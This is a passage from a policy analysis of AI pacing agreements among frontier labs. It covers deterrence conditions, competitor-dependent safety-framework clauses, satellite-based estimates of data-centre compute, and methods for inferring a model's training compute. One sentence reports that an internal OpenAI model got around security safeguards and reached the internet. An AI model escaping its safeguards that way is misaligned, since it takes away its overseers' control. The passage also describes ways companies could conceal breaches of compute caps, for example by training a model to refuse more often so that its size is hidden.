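They could also suspend the limit temporarily instead of dropping it for good, so that a false alarm does less damage. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a suspension must last at least ten quarters to deter cheating, but few limits agreed today would still make sense after two and a half years.

If the threat of restarting the race works, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false, and the companies may suspect this. They still have to respond, because a company that expects to be forgiven has no reason to comply. But executives are unlikely to restart a race over evidence they privately think is mistaken. The agreement would do better to set the response in advance and keep it mild enough that the companies would actually carry it out.

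### Detection lag

Sometimes discovery is certain but slow. If rivals find out after k quarters, the cheat collects g in each of those quarters and loses L per quarter from then on. The gain is worth g(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) and the loss d^k·L/(1 − d), so compliance requires:

d^k ≥ g/(g + L)

The right-hand side is 0.75 in the example. Since 0.9² is 0.81 and 0.9³ is 0.729, the lag can be at most two quarters. With a lag of two quarters, a cheat gains 5.7 and then loses 8.1, but with a lag of three, it gains 8.13 and then loses only 7.29.

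A yearly audit would therefore come too late to deter a company that started cheating just after the auditor left, even if the auditor never missed anything. It would be enough only if L were about 1.6 instead of 1. The lag can be even longer for models that a company keeps in-house.

### When the response comes too late

All these conditions assume that rivals can still hurt a company after catching it cheating. A company that has used its breach to gain a permanent lead may no longer care whether the others keep their promises.

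Suppose rivals are certain to notice a breach within one quarter, so a company that cheats gains 3 and then loses 9 when they respond. Suppose also that the breach has a small chance, s, of winning a lead worth 100 and putting the company beyond any response. Cheating is then worthwhile if 3 + 100s is more than 9(1 − s), which happens when s is above about 5.5 per cent. Better monitoring can't fix this, because detection is already certain. The agreement would have to stop the breach before it succeeded, or forbid some earlier step that is less valuable by itself.

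This matters most for recursive self-improvement, where a few months of secret progress might make the next few months much faster. The resulting lead might not be permanent, since rivals might catch up by copying published results or hiring the leader's staff, and a government might step in. But a company that believes the lead would be permanent would still be tempted to seek it.

A company that expects the race to be decided soon puts little value on cooperation after that, which lowers the discount factor d. With g = 3 and L = 1, the promise holds at d = 0.75 only if cheating is certain to be detected, and at any lower d it fails even then. The people who most want an agreement tend to think that AI is about to improve very quickly. If company leaders share that view, they have a stronger reason to cheat.

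### When only one rival knows

A company may learn of a breach without being able to prove it to anyone else. For example, an engineer who has changed jobs might tell her new employer that her old employer exceeded the limit, but not be free to say so publicly. The new employer can respond by no longer observing the limit itself. The other parties will then clearly see only the new employer's breach, not the earlier one that prompted it.

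A response from one company is also weaker than a response from all of them. Suppose there are six parties and that L is 1 when all five rivals respond, and proportionally less when fewer do. If only one responds, L is 0.2 and even certain detection does not deter a breach. If two respond, L is 0.4 and q must be at least 83 per cent to deter one. So for an agreement among several companies, q should be the chance that enough rivals are convinced of the breach, which may be much lower than the chance that one of them finds out.

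A government might help by collecting evidence that companies do not want to show each other. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours combining collective action among companies with government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring and coordination. This combination could raise both q and L, although OpenAI had not yet published its detailed proposals for pacing when it wrote the paper.

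### Clauses that already depend on rivals

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they will test models for severe risks and respond to the results. The evaluation group METR compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. These conditions depend on whether a company's own protections have kept up with its models. OpenAI and Anthropic also have clauses that depend on what their competitors do.

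OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. The framework has two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open new routes. If another company develops or releases a model at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

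Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it was new. In terms of the repeated game, though, it looks a bit like a limited response to a breach, because a company that drops its safeguards can expect a rival to relax its own, but not as far. This is probably too weak to deter anyone, since the company that breached still has lower costs.

To invoke the clause, OpenAI would need to observe both a rival's capabilities and its safeguards. With a released model, one answer may reveal both. If an ordinary account gets real help with a dangerous task, the model is capable and its refusals and filters have failed. If the model refuses, OpenAI learns little about what it can do. OpenAI tests its own models using versions that almost never refuse, but it can't get such a version of a competitor's model. Some safeguards are also hard to see from outside. A rival might ban suspicious users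 only after several attempts, so a short test could miss a protection that works.

The clause says "develop or release", but this evidence can cover only released models, because OpenAI has no access to a model that a rival keeps internal. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, mentions only release, and in practice the clause probably applies only to release.

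Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, using any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. This is a lower standard than the rigorous confirmation the clause requires, and the framework does not attach the clause's other conditions to it. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

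Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, contains three commitments that apply only when Anthropic has enough evidence about its competitors. Until February 2026, the policy promised protections regardless of what other companies did. Since then, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

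| Clause | What the company must know | What follows | If it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: careless rival | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, within limits | The safeguards stay |
| Anthropic: clear lead | No competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | Anthropic delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | No duty to delay |
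| Anthropic: careful rivals | All competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | Anthropic matches or exceeds their protections, and delays until it can | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic: better method | A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | No duty to match it |

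The two companies differ most in the last column. If OpenAI cannot find out what a rival is doing, it has to keep its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's commitment does not apply if Anthropic lacks that information. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. But a rival can't count on a pause that depends on Anthropic's judgement.

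The evidence Anthropic needs is also much harder to get. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is a plausible reason. To apply this definition to a competitor, Anthropic would need to know how much of the competitor's research its models could do, or how fast its unreleased models are improving. Anthropic revised the definition in July and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to pin down even for its own models.

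Applying the clear-lead clause would require establishing that no competitor will soon reach that level, which means knowing the plans and prospects of every serious developer, including secretive ones. The duty to delay also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival could release Anthropic from the promise by exaggerating its own progress, which it might do just to impress investors.

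The better-method clause is the easiest to apply, because companies often publish their safety techniques. It is also the weakest of the three.

Outsiders can see somewhat more of how Anthropic uses such comparisons. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models. If it thinks the risk across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors' models create much of that risk anyway, it must describe in the report what it knows about those models' capabilities and protections. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Competitors can then dispute how Anthropic describes them, although it may redact sensitive parts and the information may be months old.

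The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomed the reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The clauses' wording makes that worry more serious. The careful-rivals clause requires strong evidence about *all* relevant competitors, so one careless company can stop it from applying, even if that company never joined any agreement. The same company's carelessness could allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards, which would give Anthropic less to match.

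Anthropic slowed down without relying on any of this. In November it delayed pre-training its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Lotz notes that both companies have acknowledged that such delays put them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's delay was unilateral, so a rival that kept training broke no promise and triggered no response. Rivals also could not easily have checked whether Anthropic had really stopped.

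Companies that wanted clauses like these to bind them could replace "strong evidence" with a list of documents, such as a risk report of an agreed kind and a published opinion from a reviewer they all accept. If a company then failed to produce one of these documents, that would count against it, and its rivals would no longer have to guess what it was doing.

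## Caps on computing capacity

Computing capacity is easier for a rival to see than anything else an agreement might limit. A large AI data centre needs land, a power supply, cooling equipment, permits and tens of billions of dollars, and each of these leaves records that outsiders can find. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), put the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, at between 1 and 3.6 years. Rivals could therefore notice a breach during construction, well before the company gained anything from it.

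Announced plans are a poorer guide. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, to pass 1 GW in February 2026, but in April it was still well short. A cap should probably count only capacity that is running or under construction.

### From satellite image to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find a data centre and estimate its size. They start with news reports, company statements, social media and satellite images, and sometimes find one data centre while looking for another. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

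Local permits provide some of the remaining information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of the generators. Companies often size the generators to cover the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest sites. Applications can also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Developers in Texas will soon have to disclose more before they build, according to *Texas to slow down data centre construction amid AI boom* (Combs, 2026).

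The cooling equipment gives the best estimate of power when no one has disclosed a figure. Nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat, so the analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The analysts estimate the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

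At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling-water flow given in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Elsewhere, the estimates came to between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value. This range probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had tuned its formula on the reference data. More generally, Epoch AI claims that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method occasionally produces large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an implausible 1.5 GW for a single building.

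Independent evidence can catch such mistakes. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the cooling equipment visible at the Colossus 2 data center in June 2026 could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. SpaceX had also disclosed numbers of chips and megawatts in its S-1, which an American company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 946 MW.

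A rival relying on permits alone would have undercounted the turbines there. Campaigners who sued over them in April 2026 believed there were 33, Mississippi's environmental regulator then confirmed 46, and the research firm Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May (Cleanview, *Colossus 1 & 2*). The company was still adding turbines, which may explain part of the difference. But the regulator also exempts turbines on trailers from permits for up to a year, so these could run without appearing in permit records. Such sites may become more common. R&D World reports that 46 planned American data centres, with about 30 per cent of all planned capacity, would supply their own electricity, which makes grid records less useful too.

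### From megawatts to FLOP

The next step is to work out how many chips the power can run:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the other parts of each server and the rest of the computing equipment. If the analysts don't know which chips are inside, they assume the owner installed the ones it was buying about three months earlier. They convert the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would have the same top speed.

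An H100 needs 1,453 watts with both overheads included, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so 1 GW of IT power can run about 700,000 of them. Each can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. If they reach 40 per cent of that speed in training, then over the 86,400 seconds in a day the site can do:

700,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a day

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 41 days, or six weeks.

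By late 2026 this calculation is out of date. Nvidia's GB200, on sale since around the end of 2024, uses 2,090 watts on the same basis but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a gigawatt of them is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. In addition, the figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit arithmetic, but most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast.

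| | 1 GW of H100s, 16-bit | 1 GW of GB200s, 8-bit | Colossus 2 (0.946 GW), 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 700,000 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| Top speed, FLOP per second | 7 × 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| FLOP per day at 40% | 2.4 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| Time for 10^27 FLOP | 6 weeks | 12 days | 13 days |

With GB200s, the same gigawatt supports more than three times as much training as in the older example. If the chips reached only 30 per cent of their top speed, the run would take 16 days instead of 12, so the choice of chip matters more here than the assumed efficiency.

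### Who is using the chips

All of this concerns a building's computing capacity. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out who rents the chips and what they use them for.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the terms for any particular site are often secret. Colossus 2 has at least three users: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself. Cleanview reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at the older Colossus 1, and that either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. These terms are public because SpaceX disclosed them in its S-1. A company can therefore gain or lose a large amount of capacity within a quarter without any construction that would show up in satellite photos.

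In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | What helps or hinders the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents its chips, but has disclosed its total power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Uses an unknown share of Google's chips |
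| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents its chips; OpenAI supplied the power figure |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Uses an unknown share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Owned most of the chips it used |

The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, which owned about as much computing capacity as it used. It is widest for the two laboratories inside large technology companies, which also use their chips to select advertisements and serve cloud customers.

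OpenAI told its investors, in a memo that later leaked, that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both could be true if Anthropic's chips were cheaper or if most of its growth came late in the year. Epoch AI used the memo to estimate Anthropic's capacity but widened the margin of error because OpenAI, as a rival, might have been biased.

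The estimate for OpenAI has a different weakness, because it depends on figures that OpenAI chose to publish. A second method, based on reported spending, gave almost the same answer for 2025. But under a cap, a company near the limit would have a reason to understate its capacity or stop publishing the figures.

Press reports suggest that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve customers, a split that satellite images could not have shown.

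### Sites that outsiders miss

Epoch AI's public database covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. Just over a year later, it covered 96 sites in several countries and an estimated 46 per cent. The 90 per cent range for that estimate is 30 to 79 per cent, so the share the database misses is uncertain. Missing sites can only make a company's total look too small.

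Sites under 100 MW are the hardest to find, and ten 90 MW sites would together nearly match Colossus 2. Some larger buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

To evade a cap, a developer could spread a training run over several such sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to advanced AI development, warns in its *Summary* of verification methods that monitoring only large data centres would encourage this. Training across sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange a lot of data quickly, but the techniques for doing it are improving.

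Honest companies may also need to spread a training run across several sites. In 2025, Anthropic expected frontier training to require data centres of 5 GW in 2028. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* should reach only about 2.3 GW that year. If Anthropic was right, developers will have to combine sites, and a cap on the size of each site would do little to limit the size of a training run.

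Overseas sites can also be studied, though it is harder, mainly because permits may not be online. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia. Analysts inferred that buildings had started operating because the colours on the cooling fans were blurred in images, which meant the fans were turning, and in one case because cars were parked outside. They estimated the site's capacity at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Images can't show who uses the site, though. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud companies to identify their clients.

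MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Outsiders already make rough counts of chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI, at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. If suppliers shipped far more chips than analysts could locate in known buildings, rivals would know that someone had hidden capacity, but not who. Smuggled chips would complicate the count, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of its Chinese figures.

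### Three ways to word a cap

| What the cap limits | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts of IT power at a company's own sites | 2, estimable from outside | Better chips raise compute without using more power |
| Number of chips owned, in H100-equivalents | 2, estimable from outside | Hardly affects companies that rent |
| Share of capacity spent on training | 3, checkable only with access | Parties must agree on what counts as training |

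A limit on gigawatts is the easiest to check, provided that the agreement specifies whether it applies to IT power, total facility power or average power draw. Otherwise, companies could honestly report different figures for the same site. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power but 19.6 GW of total facility power, and Epoch AI notes that data centres' average draw is typically only 60–80 per cent of their capacity.

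The margin of error is tolerable. If 80 per cent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are equally likely in both directions, about 95 per cent should be within a factor of 1.7. If rivals complained only when an estimate was more than 1.7 times the cap, they would wrongly accuse a company exactly at the cap about one time in 40, and catch one at twice the cap roughly three times in four. For a company with ten equal sites, independent errors would largely cancel, and the estimated total should usually be within about 17 per cent of the true figure, but a mistake in the cooling formula would not cancel because it would affect every site.

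Rivals can also buy a second set of satellite-based estimates from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes. These sometimes differ from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI listed Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

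The larger problem is that power is an imperfect measure of compute. New Carlisle has more IT power than Colossus 2 but only about three-quarters of its compute, because Amazon's chips do less computation per watt. At Horinger, a megawatt provides about 40 per cent as much compute as at Colossus 2. A common limit in gigawatts would therefore allow more compute to companies with better chips, and would become looser as chips improved. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for compute every seven months. If chips kept improving at the rate this implies, a company could double its compute about every two years by replacing its hardware, without using more power.

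Counting chips in H100-equivalents would solve that, but a cap on chips *owned* would barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic, which mostly rent theirs. Adding "or rented" would close this loophole but make the cap harder to check. Outsiders could still make rough estimates, but someone would have to read the rental contracts to settle a dispute, so the cap is grade 3. There is a precedent for this wording in a draft White House compact on electricity costs, which covered capacity that companies leased as well as data centres they owned, according to E&E News' *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes*.

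A cap on the share of compute used for training comes closest to what the parties care about, but a rival cannot check it from outside. It also raises the same disputes over definitions as the promise to devote 20 per cent of compute to safety. For example, the parties could disagree over whether experiments count as training, since a company could run hundreds of small training jobs and call them research.

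### Proposals to limit new capacity

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build, but does not suggest a number. Under the plan, which borrows from nuclear non-proliferation, each country would declare its large sites, account for its chips and admit inspectors. The blog argues that even a coarse limit would delay recursive self-improvement considerably, because such improvement depends on adding huge amounts of capacity. That may be too optimistic, since developers could still improve their algorithms, install better chips and move existing chips from serving customers to research.

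Other proposals rely more on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting training and verifying the limits by tracking chips and how countries use them. According to Rodriguez and Cox, countries in AI 2040, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, use a cap-and-trade system for compute to hold growth to one doubling a year. In such a system, anyone who wanted more compute than their allowance would have to buy permits from someone else.

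Politicians have proposed limits too, often because of electricity prices or local opposition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the building of new data centres (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). New York has paused, for up to a year, state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that moratoriums will not slow projects already under way. A pause in one state also does not stop a developer from renting capacity in another.

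The main objection to any cap on capacity is that it limits customer service as well as training. If a company divides its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI reportedly did, a cap that cut its research by 90 per cent without changing the split would also cut its customer service by 90 per cent. The company could instead protect its research by turning customers away, but then it would lose a lot of revenue and its research would slow very little. An agreement among competitors to limit the capacity that serves their customers would also closely resemble a cartel restricting output, so companies would be rash to sign one without the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested.

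The companies also wouldn't easily agree on the level of a cap. At the end of 2025, a common cap of 1.2 million H100-equivalents would have made OpenAI give up almost a third of its compute while letting SpaceXAI nearly double its own. A freeze at existing levels would have preserved OpenAI's advantage.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead suggests setting minimum shares of compute for certain uses, so that companies can keep earning revenue from customers. For example, 70 per cent could go to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research whose results the company publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would have to check these shares and make sure that no "customer" was generating training data and sending it back to the company.

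If an agreement limited only the share of compute used for training, the companies would keep buying chips, and they could switch all of them to training if the agreement collapsed. A cap on capacity mostly avoids this problem. The AI Futures Project calls the spare compute "dry tinder". Because of this danger, its AI 2040 proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" between countries.

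## Limits on training runs, estimated from released models

A limit on training runs restricts how much compute goes into any one model. A company could still buy any number of chips and serve any number of customers, so the main objection to a cap on capacity does not apply. But a rival has to wait until the company releases the model, then open an account and estimate the training compute from the model's answers.

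### Six operations per parameter per token

Researchers estimate the compute behind a language model with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, and N is the number of parameters, or weights. D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. Text that the model goes through twice counts twice. To process one token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter.

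Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that N should include only these active parameters. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but, as its name indicates, only 17 billion are active for each token.

A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would need:

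6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just under 10^26 operations, the threshold California's SB 53 uses and an obvious candidate for a cap. Anyone can do this calculation for an open-weight model if the developer also discloses the number of training tokens. For a closed model, a rival has to infer both the parameter count and the number of training tokens.

### Price and speed

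A larger model takes more work per token, so it costs more to run and tends to answer more slowly. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used price and speed to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and modelled what smaller versions would cost to run on rented Nvidia chips. The resulting estimate for GPT-4o was about 200 billion parameters, or an eighth of GPT-4's size, which Erdil warned could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

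The estimate depends on a guess about OpenAI's profit margin. It also depends on how OpenAI runs the model, because a provider can serve the same model faster at a higher cost per token. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* describes this trade-off.

Prices have since become an even weaker clue to a model's size. According to Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged "llm-pricing"*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Their predecessors both cost $10 and $50. It is more likely that the companies were watching each other's prices than that they built models of the same size twice in a row. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Anthropic doesn't, but Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* cautions that prices need not reflect costs. A company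 that had breached a limit could also hide the breach by accepting a lower profit margin.

### What public interfaces gave away in 2024

For a while, outsiders could learn a closed model's width almost exactly. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent the text just before it picks the next token. Some companies let software developers see and adjust the probabilities a model assigned to possible next tokens, and two research teams found that this information revealed the width.

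Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The older models ada, babbage and babbage-002 had widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536, and each measurement cost $1 or $2. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the team not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team also recovered the entire final layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12.

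Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, which they obtained for less than $1,000. They measured a width of about 4,600 but guessed that the true width was 4,096, because stray errors could only push the measurement up and designers usually choose powers of two. Most known models of that width had around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters, and possibly far more in total. The width therefore gives only a rough idea of N and no information about D.

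After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in ways that made such measurements harder or more expensive. The team also showed that a provider could disguise a model's width, by making a small model 768 wide appear 1,024 wide. This trick would not help a company hide a breach, because the company would want its model to look smaller.

Finlayson and colleagues would have preferred providers to leave the access open, partly because customers can use it to detect unannounced changes to a model. Parties to an agreement could restore the access for one another, but each would reveal a detail of its model's design to competitors.

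### What a model has memorised

More recent methods estimate a model's size using only its answers to ordinary questions. A model can't infer the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store the year in its parameters, each of which can hold only a few bits. A model that correctly answers a great many such questions must therefore be large.

For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Li wrote 1,400 questions ranging from common knowledge to the research topics of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then predicted the size of each model from the other 92. The prediction was within a factor of two of the true size for 72 per cent of the models, and the 90 per cent range extended by a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

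The results for closed models have been much less stable. Li's first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, according to Thompson, who compiles estimates of model sizes. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found that its scoring rule contradicted the paper and inflated small models' scores. They also found that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, below the bottom of Li's range, though they did not trust that number either. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and then published a revision that puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The highest of the three central estimates is more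 than six times the lowest, mostly because the researchers scored the answers differently.

Li has only two open models above one trillion parameters for comparison. GPT-4, which is outside the sample, provides a rough check. Its score in the revised version corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, around a third of the 1.8 trillion given in Erdil's article.

Refusals also distort the results, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of one set of hard questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent. Claude Opus's estimated size fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. A company could hide a large model's size by training it to answer "I don't know" more often. The same training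 also makes a model's answers reflect its uncertainty more accurately, so a rival would struggle to show that the company meant to hide the size.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a different test of memory to estimate a model's size. It gives the model fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and counts how often the model supplies the right next word. For 19 open models that use all their parameters on every token, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, the method gave only a minimum size, which was correct every time but ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size.

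| Model | Nikolić: at least | Li: estimate | Li: 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 0.8 trillion | 0.2–2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |

Li's method makes GPT-4.1 the largest of the four models, while Nikolić's makes it tied for smallest. These results are compatible only because a minimum can be far below the true size. Nikolić also assumes that the provider is not trying to conceal the model's size, but a company in breach of an agreement would try to conceal it.

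Both methods also mostly measure the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, because its knowledge is spread over all of them. The compute formula uses only the active parameters. For the six open models in Nikolić's comparison whose names give both numbers, the total is 6 to 27 times the active count.

### Tokens, test scores and hardware

None of these methods gives the number of training tokens. A rival could instead estimate it from the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute and recommend roughly 20 tokens per parameter. But a company with many customers has good reason to train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Erdil points out that Meta used more compute for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 2 70B without making the model bigger. The example with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP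 has 100 tokens per parameter. A rival who assumed 20 would estimate 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and see no cause for concern.

Rivals can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores, without knowing N or D. Epoch AI collects the scores of models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve for each benchmark, and uses the curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce a closed model's scores. Its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* used this method for language models, including Chinese ones, whose developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate.

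The curves go out of date quickly. Li found that open models of a given size gained about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A rival using year-old reference models could mistake a gain of about 24 points from better training methods for the effect of a much larger run. Scores on Li's own questions barely changed over time for models of the same size, which supports using factual knowledge for these estimates.

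Company statements can settle the matter when they exist. OpenAI once disclosed that it had trained an image model for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Each V100 has a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and Epoch AI assumed that the chips reached 30 per cent of it:

2,500 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Without a disclosure like this, records of a company's hardware show only what it could have trained. At the rate worked out for 8-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 32 hours. Almost any frontier developer could therefore have breached a cap of that size, so having the chips is no evidence of a breach.

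Epoch AI sorts its estimates by whether they should be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the truth. Its estimate for GPT-4 is in the last group because it relies on second-hand reports of how long the training took and what hardware it used.

### How much the error matters

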